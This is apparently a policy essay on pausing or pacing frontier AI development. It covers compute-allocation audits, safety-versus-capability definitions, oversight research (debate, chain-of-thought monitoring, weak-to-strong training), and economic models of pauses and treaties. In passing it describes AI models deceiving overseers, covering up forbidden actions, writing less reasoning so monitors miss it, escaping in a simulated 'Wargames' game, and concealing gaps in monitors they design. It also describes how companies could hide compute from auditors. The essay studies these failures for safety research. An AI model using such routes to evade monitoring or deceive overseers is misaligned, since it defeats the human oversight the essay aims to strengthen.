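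Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike had run the team and criticised the company under his own name. The two accounts make it likely that OpenAI fell well short of its pledge. This happened during a race, when safety researchers were competing for chips with the teams building the next model. A pause would weaken that competition, so the same pledge might be easier to keep. But customers would still want the chips, and a pledge with no yearly schedule and no auditor would be just as easy to break quietly.

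### Checking where the compute goes

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules. The disclosures would also have made it possible to check OpenAI's pledge.

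Dean and Larsen describe four steps:

1. Log the work. The company records every job and the chip time it uses. For a research job, the log includes the owner, code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For a customer's job, it includes the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company will train on the result. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep that customer's data.
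2. Classify it. The company converts time on different chips into a common unit, then uses AI classifiers and staff to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. It also estimates how much compute sits idle as spares, during breakdowns or in newly delivered racks.
3. Publish the result. Every two weeks, perhaps, the company discloses the split, its methods, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classified as non-capability work, chosen at random but weighted towards those that use the most compute.
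4. Audit it. An independent third party checks the disclosure.

In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues listed possible auditors, including certified private firms, a government agency and representatives of rival companies. AI systems could do some of the auditors' reading. A company can wipe their memory afterwards, so they might see commercial secrets without retaining them.

Dean and Larsen want false reports to have consequences. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that large AI developers publish under a California law, SB 53. As soon as possible, they would move it somewhere with real legal liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. They expect this to encourage internal checking too, since a chief executive would want to be sure the published numbers were true.

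A company can cheat by mislabelling compute the auditors see or by using compute they don't see. For example, its researchers could have a publicly released model do AI research through what looks like a customer account, then bring the results back to the company. They could use another company's model in the same way. If the account kept no transcripts, an auditor would see how much text the model had processed but not what it was about.

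Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassified projects, partly because neither requires anyone to lie. A team that needs chips will describe its project in whatever terms get them, and its managers may believe the description. They concede that the basic procedure is too weak to verify an actual slowdown, when companies would have much more reason to cheat. With extra measures, they think, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the 4 percent that non-capability research receives in their "before" example. Auditors could then confirm that a company had drastically cut capability research, but not tell whether it had increased safety research.

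Physical measurements could make AI training harder to hide. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by an AI chip while it idled, trained models and answered queries. A detector built only from recordings of permitted work, which was idling and answering queries, caught all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among permitted queries, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording permitted work, the detector could later miss training without any sign that something was wrong.

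Even a perfect detector of this kind would only partly solve the problem for a pause that allows safety research. Kimpson's test treated all training as forbidden, but many safety experiments involve training models. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more broadly that, for agreements between hostile states, totals such as the share of compute spent on training reveal little about covert development. It proposes collecting evidence about individual jobs instead, which would help inspectors find out what the training was for.

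### When safety research also advances capabilities

If a company trains a model to find mistakes in another model's code, human reviewers can use it to supervise an AI programmer. The company can also use the model's criticisms to train a better AI programmer, so the same experiment is both safety and capability research. A record of the chips, code and data would not be enough to classify the experiment as one or the other, because the difference lies partly in what the company does with the result.

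Dean and Larsen would count compute as capability work if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety. Under that rule, the mistake-finding model would use up part of the company's 15 percent. So would much other research on scalable oversight, because a method that helps people judge difficult work can often help train models to do that work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capability research than too little. A company under a cap has an incentive to relabel its projects, so they want a definition that would slow AI progress even if companies tried to get around it. They would worry less about work that uses little compute. They reject the simplest robust definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, partly because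 companies need compute left over to improve safety. But if their own definition proved too hard to apply, one simplification they suggest is dropping the exemption for narrow safety work.

That simplification would defeat much of the purpose. A strict definition of safety research protects the slowdown but discourages companies from doing the safety research closest to real products, while a loose one would let them continue capability research by calling it safety research. Lifland and colleagues' publication rule avoids some of this difficulty because auditors only have to check that the company published the work. They also consider having auditors estimate how much a company would gain from applying its safety researchers' findings to its best models, with regulators adjusting the safety floor accordingly. This would address the mistake-finding model more directly than a label would,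 but it would require auditors to predict the commercial value of unfinished research.

Carlsmith sees the same difficulty in the design of a pause as a whole. A pause has to stop dangerous research but allow the alignment research it is meant to buy time for. Rules that shut down all AI development would be easier to write and enforce. Some people would accept such rules because they expect little from alignment research on current systems, or fear that it would lead to breakthroughs in capabilities. They would use the time to enhance human abilities instead, or give up on advanced AI.

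Carlsmith disagrees. He doubts that a global ban could last for decades, and he thinks the time gained by a pause should mainly be used for alignment research on real AI systems. That includes research done by AI, because he thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. The pause he prefers would therefore keep capable models running and let them do AI research, but the same ability makes them useful for building their successors. He objects to relying on enhanced humans because they too might eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, and would then need rules for doing so safely.

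Carlsmith points out that sharing safety research between rival countries can also reveal commercial and military secrets, and that algorithms leaked from permitted work could speed up a secret project elsewhere. He considers this problem more manageable for safety research than for the evidence a country would need to show before resuming development, because countries could keep some safety findings to themselves. But they would then have to repeat each other's work, which would use up some of the time the pause had gained.

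## Whether extra time produces better oversight methods

Even if a pause gave safety researchers more chips and colleagues, they would still need AI models good enough to test their methods on and time for work that has to be done in sequence. A pause adds time but stops the training of stronger models. Whether it produces better oversight therefore depends on what researchers lack most, which differs by method.

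### What holds back each method

The theory of debate still has gaps. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that the honest debater can't find, even if they know the conclusion is wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when debate stays reliable despite such arguments. This kind of work needs mathematicians and time but hardly any compute, so a pause would suit it well.

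Testing debate as an oversight method requires debaters skilled enough to mislead a judge. Researchers proposed debate in 2018, but the studies of debate between language models that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites date from 2024. Earlier models probably argued too poorly for a test to be informative. Current models argue well enough, and if the judges are people, the main limit on testing is now likely to be their time.

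AI-assisted critique also needs people. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants worked through difficult tasks by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. Such experiments need tasks that are too hard for the participants but whose answers the experimenters already know. These tasks get harder to find as models overtake the experts who would write them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes many cases in which feedback from a small specialised model improved a strong one, so strong critics are not always necessary. More time would help here mainly by letting researchers write better tasks and recruit more people.

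Weak-to-strong training depends most on access to stronger models. Researchers test it with a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger one in place of the future AI. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company has had Claude look for better ways for weak models to train stronger ones. But hundreds of such experiments might not show whether a weak model's mistakes resemble a person's. A related method, recursive reward modelling, also depends on access to stronger models. *Confirmation bias* describes it as a chain in which models trained to predict human preferences help to train more capable models, which then help to train the next. During a pause, the chain would end at the newest permitted model.

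Interpretability researchers are short of time, partly because new models keep them busy. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team used to work mainly towards a full account of how neural networks function, but over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also put much effort into investigating incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems on which experiments can show progress. With fewer new models to investigate, both teams could return to slower work, but they might not want to, because DeepMind's researchers changed course partly to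 get better evidence that their methods worked.

A team that tunes a monitor to one model may have to start again with the next, and a pause would give it time to finish. The simplest monitors read what a model writes, including its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The alternative is to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which requires access that outside researchers usually lack.

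A lack of compute can also limit progress, as Leike complained it did for his team at OpenAI. But in most of these cases, people's time or access to suitable models seems to matter more. A pause would help debate theory, interpretability and monitoring the most, and weak-to-strong training the least.

### When the overseer is weaker

Engels and colleagues ran the experiment with four oversight games in which debate did best and every method did worse against stronger systems. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to get past it. They had language models play both roles and gave each model an Elo rating, of the kind chess players have, for its skill in each role. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

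p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between pairs of answers. They then fitted a curve for each role showing how skill rises with general ability, and used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an AI with a general rating 400 points higher than the overseer's.

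The estimates allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Three stages with a 90 percent chance of success each would have only a 73 percent chance of all succeeding, so the calculation optimizes the number of stages.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Role that gains more from general ability |
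|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one hidden Mafia player | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Pick the right side from a transcript | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseer |

At this gap, debate added almost nothing to guessing. Its result seems far better than the other three because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The other three results are poor for a safeguard against an AI that might do serious harm.

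The last column is more encouraging. In three of the games, overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did, so a developer might improve its odds by using its best permitted model as an overseer. The exception is Backdoor Code, the game most like reviewing a 30,000-line change. Even there, more able opponents were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but no better at hiding it.

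The tests were small and used models that are now old. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive, because they could not retrain the many proprietary ones. A model that had learned to deceive during training might do it better. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how today's oversight would perform. The finding that success depends on the gap is more useful for designing a pause. It is a reason to resume in small steps, each checked by a model that developers already have reason to trust, and it implies that any sudden burst of progress after a pause would be more dangerous.

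Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if developers face such a test repeatedly and a single failure means losing control for good. With a hypothetical 10 percent chance of failure per test, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven tests, or three and a half years if the tests come every six months. A slowdown that spaced the tests a year apart would stretch this to seven years without making any one model safer. But if researchers used the extra time to cut the failure rate to 1 percent, the chance of still being in control would not fall to half until about the 69th test.

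### Whether present models can teach researchers enough

In 2023, some opponents of a pause argued that it would make alignment research worse. They reasoned that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to watch a model misbehave, correct it and watch again. A pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which these critics thought developers could already align fairly well.

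The critics saw the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental pause. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they turned to theory and toy problems, and the critics believed little of that work helped with modern systems. The critics also thought alignment and capability research were so entangled that one could hardly advance without the other.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak because researchers then had no capable models, whereas during a pause they would still have the strongest ones ever built. The point about feedback is stronger. A researcher who spent 2025 perfecting a way to read models' written reasoning could not have measured how much of its reasoning Mythos 5.2 would leave unwritten. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, writes that he considers most current language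 models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, the failures that matter most may not appear in any model that researchers could study during a pause.

Amodei thinks the objection was sound in 2023 but no longer is. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because it let researchers study a real failure by a large group of agents.

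He may underrate the older models. Bowman and colleagues, Amodei among them, took their 2022 results as an encouraging sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with models they already had. The two views are compatible if they concern different methods. Researchers can test whether an assistant helps people judge answers as long as it knows things those people don't, but testing whether a monitor catches a scheming AI requires an AI capable of scheming.

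Researchers can also partly make up for the lack of newer models by working with older ones. A company that has kept three generations of a model can develop a method on the oldest and apply it unchanged to the other two. If the method fails there, nobody should rely on it for a fourth generation. Success would be weaker evidence, because the fourth might differ in some way the first three did not, but a developer could run this test throughout a pause. The 2023 objection therefore applies much more strongly to a long pause at a single level of capability than to a series of short ones, each with a new model to study.

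The same concern leads many people to value research more when dangerous systems are closer. Shortly before those systems arrive, the available models would closely resemble them, researchers would know better which failures to look for, and AI could do more of the work. On this view, developers should save most of the delay for that period. A pause that came too early might be wasted if it used up political support while researchers could learn little.

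Saving a pause for the last months before superintelligence requires knowing roughly when superintelligence will arrive. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks it might arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows down. He draws partly on an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic. He wants a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. If his forecast is about right, the most valuable months for a pause have nearly arrived, and anyone who waits for better models before pausing may wait too long.

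Some research also cannot be left to the end. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the last, so extra people cannot do the steps in parallel. If it does, a two-year pause would cover at most a fifth of the work, however good the models were. Nobody has shown that alignment research must be done serially, but theoretical work on debate may have to be, and the researchers doing it gain little by waiting for a more capable model.

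### Whether methods carry over to stronger models

An oversight method that researchers develop during a pause has to work on models that do not exist yet. Most experiments have addressed the easier question of whether training a model in one situation changes how that same model behaves in others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Claude models. Training one to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer using only the test could not have known whether the model's behaviour had improved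 more broadly.

Lindsey is more pessimistic about the general record, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found training that failed to carry over. Together, the two accounts suggest that researchers can find training that works broadly, but they have to look for it and check it with tests that played no part in the training. Extra time would help them search and test.

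The most direct evidence on whether a method carries over to a stronger model comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and found fixes that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were designed for. That is encouraging for a method built on a frozen model, but the next generation may differ in how it is trained as well as in size.

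How much this matters depends on the method. A developer can repeat a training recipe on each new model and rerun the audits, so it has a fair chance of noticing if the recipe stops working. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could fail unnoticed. If a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, the monitor would flag fewer problems, and the developer might mistake that for good behaviour. A pause could produce an excellent monitor for existing models that became obsolete within months of the restart, unless researchers had also worked out how to tell when it was failing.

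### AI systems that do the safety research

AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devised the fixes that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested. Each agent took a single failure, searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then measured the result on public safety tests and tried to improve it.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The agents' best methods also held up in longer simulated conversations and on a test the agents had not trained for, so the agents had not just learned to do well on particular questions. Eight hours is a short time for a research project, though, and it is hard to tell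 from this comparison what the same people could do in six months.

If people's time is the main limit on safety research, agents like these could multiply the research done in a month. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and each training run in this experiment needed very little compute. The agents could also ease the shortage of human alignment researchers that worries Carlsmith. He doesn't think automation makes a pause unnecessary, because the time available would still matter even if AIs did all of the alignment work.

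AI can speed up oversight research only so much, because some steps will not go faster. People will still need as long to judge a debate, and a large training run will still take weeks. If AI did four fifths of the work almost instantly and the rest continued at its present speed, the whole project would go at most five times faster, and a two-year pause would yield at most ten years of research at the old pace. If half the work stayed slow, the same pause would yield at most four years. No published experiment establishes which share is realistic for oversight, although formal models of a pause require a value for it.

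The more serious problem is that somebody has to check what the agents produce. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests for them already existed, so a test, rather than a fallible person, decided whether a fix worked. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, and their first example is scalable oversight. Citing work by Bowkis and colleagues, they warn that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such tasks because people may overlook its errors. Worse, an AI acting to reduce its supervision could propose a monitor with a gap it had concealed.

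Safety researchers would need good oversight to trust the AI that was inventing better oversight. Some checks partly avoid this circularity. A computer can check a formal proof about debate regardless of the motives of the AI that wrote it. People can also plant faults in code and measure how many an AI-designed monitor finds, though this covers only the faults they think to plant. Carlsmith considers it especially important to make the automated alignment researchers themselves safe, and Jurkovic wants some technical staff to work on aligning and controlling the earliest of them. A pause could serve this narrower aim well because these systems would be close to those developers already have.

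Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research remains "enormously challenging", even now that researchers can measure many common failures. Automation will probably speed up the measurable parts of this research first. A company could then spend a pause making known failures rare and still not know whether it could supervise a model more capable than its staff.

### A year or two, or many years

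In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), published the day after Amodei's second essay.

| | Amodei | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Many years to make the risk very small |
| Present state of the science | Current models can teach researchers a great deal | Researchers are more than a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence |
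| What to do now | Keep developing AI, but more slowly | Pause AI research and development as soon as possible |
| Agreement with China | Seek one, while US companies slow down anyway | Probably essential, because the US lead is far shorter than the delay needed |

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable. If a two-year delay cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10, Amodei could fairly say it had greatly reduced the risk, even if Lifland fairly considered 10 percent intolerable. But Amodei went further in his second essay, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though he did not say how long those choices would take. Lifland thinks Amodei believes a slowdown within the United States might be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright.

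Automated research does not explain the difference, because Lifland expected to need many years even after allowing for what he calls AI companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety work with AI.

The two men differ more over what kind of problem alignment is. Careful engineering, better audits and more staff could achieve a lot in two years if superintelligence will go wrong in roughly the ways that current models do. If it will go wrong in new ways, researchers may first need a theory that nobody yet has. Mowshowitz calls the optimistic view a belief in operational excellence combined with moderate caution. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the same approach will keep working. In his response, Lifland doesn't derive his "many years" from a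 research plan either.

The experiments support a shorter estimate for overseeing models near today's level than for overseeing far stronger AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents fixed known failures with training runs of half an hour, and researchers could plausibly build much better monitors for today's models, or slightly stronger ones, within a year or two. Research on overseeing far stronger AI has moved more slowly. Eight years after researchers proposed debate, the support for it is still mainly theoretical. Much of that time passed without capable models or many researchers, so future work might go faster, but this history gives no reason to expect a finished method within two years. If developers intend to build superintelligence, Lifland's estimate looks closer to the truth.

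The measures now on offer would not provide even the shorter period. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 day waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This estimate generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. In his model, the six-week delay to pretraining results in a delay of only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but they would have to be several times too low for the delays to add up to a year.

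## Formal models of what a pause buys and how long it can last

The safety benefit of a year-long AI pause depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes. Nobody has measured that rate, but a model can show what a pause would achieve at any assumed rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds such a model and asks what a government could promise about risk and delay.

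### Compute, safety knowledge and danger

The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company's compute doubles every six months, and the company devotes 45 percent of it to serving customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Better AI speeds up capability research, so half of the progress comes in the last three months.

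The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, if it has not happened already. Part of the hazard comes from operating the current model, which can go wrong in any month of use. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both:

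hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each unit of progress, and speed is the amount of progress per month. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard of every later model. A pause sets speed to zero, which removes the danger of advancing but leaves h. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it would increase the total danger if researchers learned nothing in the extra time.

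Knowledge grows faster when s, the share of compute that goes to safety research, is larger:

monthly growth of S = 0.086 × y, where y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 0.05)

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning comes from studying models the company has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling the share only doubles it.

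### The same year spent three ways

Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start of the period and then develops AI exactly as it would have, but a year later. The benefit depends heavily on how it uses the compute freed from capability research.

| What happens during the year | Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning (y) | Later hazard multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
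| No pause | – | – | 1 | 75% |
| All research compute goes to customers | 0% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 5% | 1 | 0.36 | 40% |
| Capability research's compute goes to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 0.11 | 15% |

For the last row, 12 × 0.086 × 2.16 gives 2.23 units of knowledge, and e^(−2.23) is 0.11. At full speed, the hazards of all 18 months add up to 1.39. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total hazard), or 75 percent at full speed. Multiplying 1.39 by 0.11 and adding the small hazard from the year of waiting gives a total hazard of 0.16, or a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

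The table is calculated from assumed parameters, so it is weak evidence of the real size of the risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, who also judged that a government-enforced limit on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treated that figure as the result of a 12-month pause with safety's share unchanged, and worked backwards to get 0.086. The 40 percent in the table is therefore an input, and the 57 and 15 percent depend on the same judgement. If safety research were half as productive, the three pauses would multiply later hazard by 0.77, 0.60 and 0.33.

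The gap between the rows also depends on assuming that half of all learning responds to compute. The model contains no researchers, although people's time seems to limit several oversight methods more than chips do. If only a tenth of learning responded to compute, giving everything to customers would multiply later hazard by 0.39, and giving the freed compute to safety would multiply it by 0.28. Moving chips to safety would then matter much less, and moving staff there might matter more than the model can show.

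Gan also compared the two extreme pauses under the more realistic assumption that compute keeps growing during a pause. The company then restarts with more compute and makes up some of the lost time, so a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only about five months. When each pause starts at its best date, the one that funds safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 54.8 percentage points, and the one that sends all compute to customers lowers it by 12.3.

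The pause with safety research reduced the risk more in each of ten versions of the model, including one in which safety research was a quarter as productive and another in which half of the knowledge stopped being useful as models advanced. It lowered the chance of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, compared with 6 to 17 for the pause without safety research. However, all ten versions assume that half of learning responds to compute, so they do not test the weakest part of the comparison.

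A permanent slowdown can do about as well as a pause. In the main version, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and giving safety research 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points, with the same maximum delay of a year. But if safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the chance by 5.4 points because dangerous models stay in use longer.

The size of any such delay is uncertain too. Dean and Larsen estimated that their 15 percent cap would gain a year, but Gan's equations give only about seven months if the cap takes effect at the start of the period. However, the two estimates measure different delays, and the cap might begin well before AI can fully automate software engineering.

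### When a pause helps most

Many people would save a pause for the moment when models are most informative. In this model, an early month is usually worth more. If the company later follows its original path, the first month of a pause lowers total hazard by roughly

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start, with safety's share unchanged, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Near the end, little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is dangerous to keep running. The value falls below zero at month 15.9. It does so at month 14.8 if customers get all the compute, and at month 16.7 if safety research gets what capability research gives up.

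Gan then tested whether it could be better to delay the pause. When safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period, it was still best to pause at the start. When half of the knowledge stopped being useful as models advanced, the best time to start moved to month 2.1, but the gain was negligible. Waiting clearly helped only when both changes were combined, in which case starting at month 9.2 lowered the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

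These results are a weaker argument against waiting than they appear, because the period begins late, once AI has automated software engineering. They favour pausing then over pausing a year later, but have no bearing on whether to pause sooner. They also depend on the assumption that the danger ends with the period, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If the danger continued, knowledge gained from a late pause would be useful for longer.

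The timing of a pause matters even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly, while starting the same pause at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. The benefit of pausing early disappears if a faster restart is itself dangerous enough, which is the worry about overhang.

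### Keeping a risk limit and a deadline

A government might promise that monthly risk will never exceed a certain level and that its companies will never fall more than a year behind schedule, for fear that a rival will overtake them. It can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and leaves aside who would measure it. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.05, so S has to reach at least 4.05, enough to halve the hazard nearly six times. With every chip on safety research, knowledge grows by 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the year of permitted delay. Dividing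 gives the lowest productivity that could possibly be enough:

4.05 ÷ (0.236 × 30) = 0.57

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the value fitted to the forecasters' judgement, no schedule can satisfy both promises. The true threshold may be higher, because using every chip for safety leaves none to develop the models.

A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" comes close to this minimum:

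1. For 12 months, all compute goes to safety research and capabilities stand still.
2. The company then follows its original path, exactly one year late. Its compute has quadrupled, so capability research that once needed half of it now needs an eighth. Safety research gets the other seven eighths until the period ends.

Learn-then-replay works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that threshold and 2 percent at the full fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, nobody knows whether another policy would work.

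Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, which sounds bearable only because services grow extremely fast in the model. Five years of services are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two years, and customers would lose all of the first two. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss rises to 43 percent.

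In the calculation, the company's compute also doubles every six months throughout. A company with no customers for two and a half years would have no revenue to pay for those chips, so governments or very patient investors would have to buy them.

If a government could rule out safety research being less productive than the full fitted value, a cheaper version would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half of the value in the first two years. Good evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be worth a great deal of money, even without counting any danger it averted.

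Keeping the monthly hazard under the promised ceiling does not by itself make AI safe. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. In one simulation, the company slowed down only when it would otherwise have broken the ceiling and moved the freed compute to safety research, and the chance of catastrophe was still 64.5 percent. Learn-then-replay does much better because most of the learning happens before the dangerous models exist.

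The 75 percent starting risk is well above the medians of 5 to 10 percent reported in surveys of AI researchers. Gan reran the model with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and got the same minimum productivities, but only because the ceiling came down in proportion. The assumption that the company follows whatever rule the government sets, and uses its safety compute for safety research, is harder to defend.

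### How long an agreement could last

A pause by one country gives a rival time to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds a second country that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, not six, because at first it makes 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader. As the gap closes, it has less to copy. At constant speeds,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

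where u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2. A related effect is part of the reason Lifland and colleagues favour slowing US companies even without a treaty: Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

How the leader uses a 12-month pause still matters when the follower keeps racing. In a full race between the two countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. The leader's pause lowers it to 29 percent if the freed compute goes to safety research, but only to 71 percent if all compute goes to customers. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both. If the follower's development continues instead, the chance is 99 percent in a full race, and a pause lowers it only to 94 percent with safety research or 96 percent with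 all compute going to customers, because the leader can do little by itself about the danger the follower creates.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, so a country that cheated later in the pause would advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of a joint pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

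Each government in the model values joint restraint at 2.5, a race at 1.0, successful cheating at 3.2 and being left behind at 0.6. Monitoring discovers cheating at a rate of m per month, and more of it costs more. Two conditions have to hold:

- Cheating must not pay. This requires m to be at least 0.383 divided by the catch-up time. The 0.383 measures temptation and equals ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), where 2.2 is what successful cheating gains over a race and 1.5 is what restraint gains.
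- Monitoring must be worth its price. Each unit of m costs a country 27, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056.

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Each of the other two dates in the table comes from changing one term of this basic agreement.

| Cooperation can last until | Terms | What the date rests on |
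|---|---|---|
| Month 18.9 | Both countries stop capability research | Chosen payoffs and monitoring cost; a six-month lead; compute that doubles every six months |
| Month 25.5 | Both also do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | A simulated 32 percent cut in risk, applied to a chosen risk of 10 percent; verification at no extra cost |
| Month 31.8 | Monitoring costs half as much | A planned length of 36 months; after month 31.8 the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies |

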